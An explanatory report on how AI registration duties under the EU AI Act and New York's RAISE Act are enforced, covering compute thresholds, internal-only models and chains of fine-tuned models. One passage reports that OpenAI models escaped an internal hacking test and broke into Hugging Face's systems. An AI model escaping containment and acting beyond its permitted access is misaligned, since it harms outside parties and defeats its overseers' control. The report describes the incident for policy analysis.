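# Enforcing AI registration: unregistered models, unreported training runs and gaps between jurisdictions

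## What AI registries record and what enforcing them requires

An AI registry is an official record of AI models, or of the companies that develop them. A regulator keeps the record and developers fill it in. Governments run similar registries for medicines, pesticides, chemicals, cars and companies, so that officials know what is on the market and whom to hold responsible for it. AI registries are recent. China announced a registry of algorithms in 2021, the European Union requires developers of the most capable models to notify the European Commission, and New York will require large developers to register from 1 January 2027.

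Enforcement is difficult because a regulator usually learns of a model from the company that developed it, and that company may prefer not to report it. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, give two motives: registering takes time, and a model that officials do not know about attracts no further regulation. They acknowledge that a registry may be neither accurate nor useful unless failing to register has consequences. The registry also cannot show which companies have failed to register, because a company with no entry may have built no qualifying model or may have built one and not reported it.

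### Training runs, weights and compute thresholds

Registration laws for advanced AI mostly concern neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. The largest version of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had 175 billion weights. During training, computers repeatedly pass examples through the network, measure the error in its output and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error. A training run is the computation that produces or changes the weights.

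A trained model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model or alter it with further training for far less than the original run cost. Copying the file leaves little trace, whereas a large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A regulator is therefore more likely to detect a model during training than to find every copy afterwards.

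Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty begins. The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP. New York's is ten times higher, at 10^26, according to IRMI's guide to the state's law, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A data centre with 25,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would perform 10^19 operations a second in total. It would reach the EU threshold in about twelve days and New York's in about 116.

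Legislators chose compute because more of it generally produces a more capable model and because developers can calculate it from their hardware and the length of the run. According to Recital 112 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, developers allocate computing resources before training starts, so they can know before the run ends that a model will cross the threshold. This will make it hard for a developer that misses the deadline to claim it didn't know.

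However, the compute needed to train a model to a given standard falls over time. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that it halves every eight to nine months. If that rate held for two years, a model as capable as one that once took 10^26 FLOP would take between a sixth and an eighth as much, which is below New York's threshold but above the EU's. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that reliance on huge training runs kept the leading developers few, large and easy for regulators to identify. It warns that if progress comes to depend on other methods, more companies may compete at the frontier, by less predictable routes.

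### Developers, models and services

What must be registered differs by jurisdiction. New York registers developers. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, requires a company to file its names, offices, owners and contacts, but not a list of its models. The EU requires notification of a particular model. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify after meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. China requires a filing for a public-facing service. The Library of Congress (2023) describes a security assessment and an algorithm filing for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

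What counts as an omission therefore depends on what the registry lists. A missing developer is probably the easiest to notice, since few companies can pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP and most of them seek publicity. Officials can also notice an unregistered public service, because they can use it themselves. If a company declares all its models but one, the missing model is much harder to find, particularly if the company uses it only internally. Under New York's filing duty, the company's entry would still be complete, because it describes the company rather than each model.

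### Where the idea of a model registry came from

In July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large models in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argued that governments knew about these models only what the companies chose to disclose. Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics who had advised OpenAI since 2018, Cuéllar was then Carnegie's president, and O'Reilly is a technology publisher.

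The proposed registry was deliberately minimal, and a model would not have to pass any test to be registered. Developers of models slightly beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, would disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The company would keep the weights and the data files. The office would keep the disclosures confidential, and a developer that made a false or inadequate one would at the least lose its registration. Using an unregistered model would be unlawful for customers as well as developers.

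Hadfield and colleagues expected most or all compliance to come from people who mean no harm. They saw this as an advantage because the duty to register would help expose those who evaded it. That holds only if someone finds the evaders by other means, since the duty gives officials grounds to act against an undeclared model only once they know it exists.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to inform the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report current and planned training, who owned the weights, how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed rules for quarterly reports that would also cover plans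 for the next six months. The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025. The duty left almost no experience of enforcement, since it lasted about fifteen months and McKernon and colleagues, writing in September 2024, knew of no model that had yet crossed the general threshold.

*AI Model Registries*, which Hadfield co-wrote, turned the Carnegie sketch into a specification. A model would qualify if it met any one of several conditions:

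- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or a fragment of one);
- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, together with training mainly on, or demonstrated ability in, a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks.

The entry would identify the responsible company and record the model's size, compute, amount and types of data, general architecture, purposes, security measures and test results. Compute, size and data are proxies for capability, which existing tests measure poorly. Whether the weights are public matters because a developer can cut off access to a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but can't recall weights that others have downloaded. The company's legal name and address would let officials contact, fine or sue it. Developers would confirm or correct their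 entries twice a year.

The timing of registration is one of two choices in this design that limit what a regulator could enforce. McKernon and colleagues would require registration before a model's public release, not before training, because they argue that early figures are unreliable and many experimental models never reach the public. They concede that a model can do harm earlier, for instance if someone steals the weights or the developer loses control of it during testing. Under their rule, a developer could keep a powerful model in-house without registering it, whereas the 2023 order covered training that was under way or only planned.

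The other choice is how much to record about hardware. McKernon and colleagues advise against collecting the locations and detailed inventories of data centres, because companies would resist and a leak would help spies and saboteurs. They would instead record total computing capacity, the name of any cloud provider and, less insistently, the number and type of chips. Total capacity allows a rough check on what developers declare. The data centre in the earlier example could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a year, so a developer could not truthfully declare ten times that. But if the developer declares one run of 10^26, two thirds of the year's capacity remains unexplained. It may have gone to serving customers, small experiments or a second large run, and a regulator could not tell which from the registry entry.

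The current form of the argument comes from Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). Its central idea is legibility, a term borrowed from the political scientist James Scott: a state can tax, police or adjudicate only what it can identify from its records, which is why early states imposed surnames and mapped land. On this view, the threshold marks the limit of what officials know about models, not the point where a model becomes dangerous. That answers critics who object that compute is a poor measure of danger, but it does not address the drift in the measure. Hadfield also argues that if business customers must check that a model is registered, perhaps automatically at each use, suspending its registration could quickly halt its deployment.

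The United States had no registration regime specific to AI as of February 2026, according to Hadfield. New York's financial regulator had opened one by November, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Five steps from a duty to a penalty

Enforcing a registration duty against an unwilling developer requires five things: a clear duty, a way to detect omissions, a way to attribute the model to a person or company, authority over that person or company, and a consequence for not complying. If any one of these fails, an omission can go uncorrected.

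The duty to register has to be clear enough that developers know beforehand whether it applies to them. Unclear rules may already have affected incident reporting, a related obligation under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. For registration, most of the uncertainty comes from modified models. A fork is a separate model made by changing an existing model's weights, and distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. In both cases, it can be unclear whether the result is a new model and who has to declare it. Even one developer's models are hard to count. GPT-3 was a family of eight models at publication, and McKernon and colleagues put the number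 of models under that name at fifty or more by 2024. They propose letting a developer register a family of models together and file a full new entry only when a version exceeds the family's best by some margin, such as 20% in size, compute or data. This would reduce paperwork but would not settle who is responsible for a version made by an outsider.

To notice that a developer has failed to report a model or training run, a regulator needs information from someone else. In the EU, the Commission may classify a model as posing systemic risk even if the provider never notified the Commission, but only after it "becomes aware" of the model. It might learn of the model from a cloud company's customer records, a data centre's electricity use, a rival or an employee. Even a clear law with severe penalties cannot be enforced against a training run that nobody outside the company knows about.

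Attribution means linking what officials have found to someone they can name. When they detect heavy computation in a data centre, the first party they can identify is the operator, who may only be renting out the chips, and they may be unable to trace weights posted under a pseudonym to anyone. McKernon and colleagues would therefore require every qualifying model to have a legally recognisable entity behind it, with a business number and a registered address. The same problem arises with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes an identifier that shows an agent was involved from a registration that ties the agent to the legal person answerable for it. Modified open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make this step harder as well as the first, because the person who made the changes may have no relationship with the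 original developer.

A regulator may know who trained a model and still be unable to compel that company to do anything, because in most cases it has power only over companies with a presence or a market in its territory. Hadfield proposes enforcing registration through buyers. Domestic business customers would face penalties for failing to check that a model is registered, so a foreign developer that wanted to sell to them would have to register. This would give the regulator no leverage over a developer that sells nothing in the country, and little over weights that people there download for free.

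Finally, the penalty has to outweigh what the developer gains by not registering. McKernon and colleagues prefer fines set as a percentage of annual turnover, because no fixed sum suits both a small academic team and a company with billions in revenue. Even a large fine deters less when the earlier steps are unreliable. Suppose a regulator has a 50% chance of noticing an undeclared model, an 80% chance of then tracing it to a company, and a 50% chance of having authority over that company. The chance of a penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%, so a developer that weighs only money will register only if the fine is more than five times what it would save by not registering. If the chance of noticing falls to 5%, the fine has to be more than fifty times the saving. For a valuable model, that could be more than the law allows or more than the company could pay.

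## Which models and developers must register

The EU and New York both tie registration to training compute, but they register different things and set different thresholds. The EU's duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. New York's duty begins on 1 January 2027. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same thresholds as New York's law but creates no registry.

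| | EU AI Act | New York RAISE Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Annual revenue | No test | Over $500 million | Over $500 million for the main duties |
| What the developer registers | Each model | The company | Nothing |
| Public record | List of models | List of developers | Developers' own publications |

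### The EU's notice for each model

The AI Act divides general-purpose AI models into two classes and requires providers to notify the European Commission only about models in the upper class. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider has duties such as publishing a summary of the training data. The upper class consists of models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. A model can therefore use almost a hundred times the training compute of the smallest general-purpose models without appearing in the Commission's records.

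Narrow models fall outside both classes, whatever their size. The guidelines give as examples models that only play chess, forecast the weather or transcribe speech. By the same reasoning, developers would probably not have to give notice of a model trained only on DNA or protein sequences. The US order of 2023, however, set a lower threshold for such models because of the risk of biological weapons. Developers who publish the weights of a model in the upper class must still give notice, since the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover that class.

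The two-week notice period can begin before training does, because the Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider should notify it within two weeks. If the estimate is below that threshold, the provider should track compute during and after training, and notify the Commission if the total is going to exceed it. The notice can be short, but under the guidelines it should include the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider arrived at it.

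A provider can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. It has to supply the evidence, and it can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still carries the risk. The provider's other duties continue while the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative in two situations. If a provider failed to give a required notification, its duties count from the moment the model met the condition. If a model is below the compute threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact, the duties start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such a decision with a formal alert. The power to designate models below the threshold is the Act's main way to cover capable models that took little compute to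 train.

Two other rules mean that a model can be missing from the Commission's records without any breach. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines also treat everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, so a company could release several much-improved versions under a single notice. Different rules apply when someone other than the provider modifies the model.

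Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission had published one by early December 2026; its page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list. A public list would help enforcement by letting rivals, researchers and employees, not only officials, notice when a model they know about is missing.

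### New York's disclosure statement

New York's law covers fewer developers because a company must meet tests for both training compute and revenue. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, requires only large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement under section 1428. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The bill defines a frontier model as a general model whose training used more than 10^26 operations.

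Few small companies could pay for a training run of that size, so the revenue test matters mainly for well-funded start-ups. A company that had raised billions from investors but sold very little could train a frontier model and not have to give New York a statement until the year after its revenues passed $500 million. It would still have to publish a basic transparency report when it released the model, so the gap is widest for start-ups that don't release their models.

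The statement is mostly about ownership. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did at any time in the previous five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, it need only list holders of 50% or more, and many listed companies have none. The developer must also name three contacts for official inquiries and renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. Developers share the cost of the office within the state's Department of Financial Services that administers the law. The department opened its filing portal on 10 November 2026, just over seven weeks before the duty begins.

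Section 1428 applies to a company that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in New York. The duty can therefore begin during training, and a company can't avoid it by keeping its models in-house. In the version published by the New York State Senate, the section's penalty clause covers anyone who develops, deploys or operates "a large frontier model", but the bill defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A court would probably read the clause as applying to large frontier developers, though a company contesting a penalty could argue that the term is undefined.

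The office will learn about individual models from other parts of the law. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Large developers must also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The bill does not require this summary to list the models, so an official could know that a company uses unreleased frontier models without knowing how many.

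California asks for much of the same information without requiring registration. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use". The main disclosures in California are due only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, as the legal writer Zhang Ying points out in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a commentary on unreleased models from the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Zhang contrasts this with an Illinois law passed in July 2026, which names development itself as a trigger and adds yearly external audits, although its core disclosures are also due only at release.

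New York will publish the names of developers that have filed, so anyone can check whether a company known to train frontier models is missing. California has no official list to check, even though a developer that publishes nothing there may be breaking the law.

### Who counts the compute

In every one of these laws the developer works out whether it has crossed the threshold. The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to do this. A provider can start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Or it can start from the model and use an approximation that works for most large language models:

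C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each weight should change takes about four more.

Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 FLOP, or 1.2 × 10^25. The provider would have to notify the Commission, but the model's compute is only 12% of New York's threshold of 10^26. To reach that threshold with the same data, the model would need about 1.7 trillion weights.

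The data centre with 25,000 chips described earlier would finish this run in 1.2 million seconds, or about two weeks. A provider that made its estimate on the first day of training and then used the whole notice period would notify the Commission just as training ended. This is why the Commission wants the estimate before the run starts, and why the Act's requirement to notify "without delay" matters as much as the two-week limit.

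The formula assumes a dense model, which uses every weight to process every token. Many large models are sparse and use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for those N is roughly the number in use. A sparse model with a trillion weights, 50 billion of them active for each token, would need only 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 10 trillion tokens. It would fall well below the EU threshold even though it is five times larger than the dense model.

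The formula also covers only the main training run, and developers now do a good deal of work afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually count the final pre-training run and leave out fine-tuning and earlier tests. The EU guidelines require providers to count all the compute that adds to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. Suppose a provider plans a main run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses another 3 × 10^24 on fine-tuning and synthetic data. The main run alone is below the EU threshold, but the total under the guidelines is 1.1 × 10^25, so the provider must notify.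 New York's bill also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers, but does not mention synthetic data.

The EU guidelines exclude from a model's declared compute any safety testing, failed experiments, exploratory research and training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. In distillation, they also exclude the compute that went into the parent model. An honest declaration will therefore be lower than the total computation in the developer's data centres, perhaps much lower. An inspector would need an explanation for the difference, but it may be entirely lawful.

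The estimate must also be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that estimated 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to notify at that stage, yet the true total could be as high as 1.235 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. That range includes the model with 200 billion weights. The threshold stays at 10^25, so a provider whose actual total passes it still has to notify. But officials would find it hard to show that a low estimate just under the threshold was dishonest rather than mistaken.

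A regulator could check an estimate by comparing the two methods, which should give similar answers, but it would need the hardware records and the sizes of the model and its dataset. The guidelines do not specifically ask for the number of weights or the amount of data in an ordinary notice, though they advise providers to supply these figures when contesting a classification. If a provider estimates that a model falls just below the threshold, the Commission receives no notice and would have to ask for the calculation.

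### Cheaper training and a fixed threshold

A compute threshold becomes less accurate as training becomes more efficient, even if compute is measured perfectly. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, a rate that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also cites. A rival developer could then match the model with 200 billion weights nine months later using 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and would not have to notify anyone.

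The article also reports that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. As more developers can afford 10^25 FLOP, more models cross the EU threshold without being among the most advanced. A fixed threshold can then cover ordinary large models while missing unusually efficient ones, and raising or lowering it makes one of these errors worse.

The EU has more ways to respond than New York. The Commission can change the threshold or add other measures of capability without a new act of parliament, and the recitals in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* call for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission also treats "high-impact capabilities" as a level that changes over time, so a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is no longer close to the frontier. New York's bill puts its 10^26 threshold in the definition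 of a frontier model. The office can write rules to implement the law and, from 2028, recommend changes to it each year, but changing the number would probably require the legislature. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using compute only as a first filter to select models for closer examination. That approach suits the EU's system better than New York's, provided the Commission has a way to find capable models below the threshold.

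### Models used only inside a company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. According to Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. It is not settled whether the AI Act covers a model that has not been released. If it does not, a developer could train a model far above 10^25 FLOP and use it every day without having to report it.

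The argument that the Act does not cover unreleased models rests on the wording of its articles. Article 2 applies the law to AI systems that providers place on the market or put into service, but to general-purpose models only when providers place them on the market. Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before it reaches the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Zhang concludes that these definitions leave a structural gap, because legislators had in mind finished products that companies release, whereas developers now improve models continuously and an unreleased model can already do serious damage.

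This reading may still be consistent with Article 52, which can require notice before training is complete. In explaining how the duty began in August 2025, the Commission's guidelines address providers that are training or planning a model "with a view to placing the model on the market". A developer could say it had no such plan. The duty to notify would then depend on an intention that outsiders can't observe and that the developer can later change.

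Pistillo sets out three arguments on the other side. The broadest is about the phrase "placing on the market", which the Act defines as first supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Under other EU product rules, commercial activity includes use in a company's own business. On that view, a company that gives a model to its own staff in Europe has placed it on the market. Pistillo notes that the Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples, but concedes that this is not the natural reading of the words and would remove most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

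His second argument is stronger. Employees usually use a system that connects a model to tools, files and an interface, rather than the model alone, and under the Act a company can put a system into service for its own use in the EU. Recital 97, one of the numbered paragraphs that open the Act and explain its purpose, adds that when a provider builds its own model into such a system, the model counts as placed on the market. The recital exempts models used for "purely internal processes", provided that these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya also says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also interprets the recital as denying them the exemption.

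This argument's weakness is that it depends heavily on Recital 97. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, but a recital can't override an article. Pistillo himself relies on that rule to reject a broad research exemption that another recital appears to offer. A developer could use the same rule to argue that Recital 97 cannot bring in a model that Article 3(63) excludes. Pistillo could answer that the exclusion covers research and prototyping, and that a model hundreds of employees use every day is no longer a prototype.

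The third argument is about the law's purpose. If the Act covered internal systems but not internal general-purpose models, it would regulate a company's weaker in-house tools and exempt its most powerful ones. This makes the narrow reading look odd, but legislators may still have enacted it.

Developers might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly. Because the Act treats product-oriented research separately, he looks to EU chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction by scale and purpose. Under that law, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. The AI equivalent of laboratory work might be training a small model with a particular flaw so that researchers can study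 it. A general model that helps engineers build the company's next product would not qualify, because research is not its only purpose and the research is aimed at a product.

Pistillo reads the Act as applying once use begins. According to Apollo Research's summary of his analysis, planning, pre-training and later improvement of the base model fall outside the Act because they come before any deployment, internal or external. This boundary is legally workable, but the company controls most of the evidence about when testing ended and use began.

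An incident in July 2026 made it a practical question whether the Act covers models that a company never releases. During an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Andrš argues that companies can't assume the Act exempts models they never release.

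Whether OpenAI had to notify the Commission of the model in this incident depends largely on facts that only OpenAI knows. If OpenAI used the model solely for research and testing, Articles 2(8) and 3(63) would favour excluding it. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to a planned trial outside the laboratory, and these models reached real systems by escaping. If OpenAI's staff also used the model for ordinary work, including in the EU, Pistillo's argument would apply and OpenAI would have had to notify the Commission. The description "internal-only research model" suggests that the model was used only for research, but does not rule out its use for ordinary work.

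OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases. The disclosure does not establish whether OpenAI had to notify the Commission of the internal model. OpenAI's wording implies that other models were also involved. If one of them was already on the market, the Act could apply to the incident because of that model alone.

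At the end of August the Commission confirmed that it had formally requested information from leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zhang reports that the requests concern systemic risk and follow the summer's incidents. The requests may lead the Commission to take a firmer position on internal models, but it acknowledges in its guidelines that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

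For now, there is a good case that EU law covers a systemic-risk model once employees in the EU use it for real work, but only a weak case while the company is just training or testing it. Most of this dispute does not arise in New York, because its law lists development and operation as triggers for coverage.

### Government and military models

The EU and New York both exclude some government work, but in different ways, and the EU's exclusion depends on purpose. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* states that the Act applies to "both public and private actors", so a civilian agency that trained a large model and placed it on the market would have to notify like any company. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. A company that sells the same model to an army and to ordinary businesses still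 has to notify, because the use is not exclusive. The article does not mention general-purpose models, so there is some doubt about whether it covers a model that a contractor trains solely for a defence ministry. If the contractor never offers that model on the market, the duty to notify probably does not arise.

New York's exclusion depends on who the developer is. The bill applies to a "person", defined as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, so federal laboratories and state agencies never have to file, even for civilian models. The bill also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, and Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to New York's research institutions. It has no general exception for military purposes, so a company that trains a frontier model for the Defense Department would have to file if it met both tests and did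 some of the work in New York. The statement describes only the company, so it would reveal little about the project.

These exclusions make unreported training runs harder to find. If a data centre is doing more computing than its declared customers account for, its operator might say the rest is classified government work. An AI regulator without a security clearance could not check that answer without help from the defence or intelligence agency concerned.

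## Forked, fine-tuned and distilled models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can make new models from them, and few of those people have to tell a regulator. They usually fine-tune the original model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. They can also prune a model, removing some of its layers to make it smaller, or merge the weights of several models into one. Distillation trains a new model on an existing model's answers, so a developer can distil a model whose weights are secret.

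Developers often use one modified model as the starting point for another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied Llemma, a model fine-tuned from CodeLlama, which Meta had fine-tuned from its own Llama 2. A registry that recorded only Llama 2 would miss the other two models.

Official records can't show how many such models exist, because most of the people who make them don't have to file anything. Research samples give some sense of the scale. For their experiments in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gathered more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion weights. They attribute the spread of fine-tuned models to cost. Meta reportedly used two clusters of 24,000 chips each to train Llama 3, whereas customising a finished model takes orders of magnitude less computing.

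### The one-third guideline

Under the AI Act, modifying a general-purpose model can create a new one, but the Act does not say when the modifier becomes its provider. The European Commission's guidelines say this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

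For a dense model, this limit in effect depends on the amount of data used. By the 6ND formula, fine-tuning all N weights on D′ further tokens takes about 6ND′ operations, so the ratio of its compute to that of the original run is D′/D. The model with 200 billion weights described earlier learned from 10 trillion tokens, so a company that fine-tuned it would become a provider only after using more than 3.3 trillion further tokens. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would take one ten-thousandth of the original compute. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same extra data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would be harder on people who modify large models.

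If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. The substitute is usually much stricter. For a base model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it lowers the limit from 3.3 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24.

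The European Commission says in its published answers about the guidelines that it set the limit high to support innovation and keep most fine-tuning outside the duties. According to the guidelines, a modification this large is likely to change a model's systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee, so the modifier should assess the risk. The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach the limit today and describes the limit as "primarily forward-looking".

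A modifier that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the new one has high-impact capabilities too, and the modifier must notify the Commission. When a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, without holding the weights, the developer may count as the modifier, because the Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor.

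The limit measures how much training someone added. Removing a model's trained refusals of dangerous requests takes far less than a third of the original compute, but it could significantly increase the model's systemic risk, which is part of the Commission's underlying test. It is unclear whether the Commission would act in such a case. The guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative", which leaves room for exceptions. The published answers are firmer and state that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third, but they also call for a case-by-case assessment.

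### Several modifications in a row

Suppose a developer notifies the Commission of an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Firm A fine-tunes the model with another 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the result. Firm B does the same to A's version, and firm C to B's. Each firm has used 30% of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold, so none of them becomes a provider. Together they have added 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 90% of the original compute. The Commission has a record of the base model but not of C's version, which was trained with almost twice as much compute.

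The guidelines do not specify whether B should measure its work against the base model or the version it received from A. The Commission includes the compute behind reused weights in a model's total, so A's version could count as 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If each firm measures against the version it received, the limit rises with each step and the firms are even further below it.

| Firm | Compute added (FLOP) | Limit measured against the base model | Limit measured against the version received | Limit if the original compute is unknown |
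|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| B | 9 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| C | 9 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The result reverses in the last column. If the base model's developer kept its training figures private and the firms could not estimate them, all three would become providers and have to notify the Commission. Secrecy about the base model therefore brings more of the firms that modify it under the law. A firm that can make an estimate benefits from a high one. Within the guidelines' 30% margin, it could put the base model at 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would raise its own limit to 1.4 × 10^25.

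Firms A, B and C would find it harder to avoid the Act's obligations if they were working together. The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed for it, so a company that hired all three as contractors and marketed the final version would probably be its provider. The guidelines have no rule for adding up the work of unconnected firms that each build on models they find online.

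Llemma is a real example of such a chain. According to Zhu and colleagues, it was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of Llama 2's original budget. This passed the one-third mark over at least two rounds of fine-tuning by different developers. The version they studied has only 7 billion weights and took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train before fine-tuning, which is too little to count as a general-purpose model under the guidelines, but developers could modify a much larger model in the same way.

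A modification can also push a model over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose the base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer had no need to notify the Commission, and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25. It is hard to say who should notify the Commission, because the modifier has added only 31%, too little to become a provider, and the original developer did not make the new version. If the modifier had added 3 × 10^24 instead, it would have become the provider of a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and would clearly have to notify.

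### How New York counts modifications

New York's law also adds up the compute used to develop a model. Under the bill published by the New York State Senate, the total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company therefore can't stay below 10^26 operations by training a model with 9 × 10^25 and using another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it later.

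The bill is less clear when two companies share the work. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But the bill defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained such a model and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power on it. Neither company meets that definition alone, so on this reading the model has no frontier developer. A state lawyer could reply that the definition of a developer refers back to the counting rule, which includes the original run and does not say who must have carried it out.

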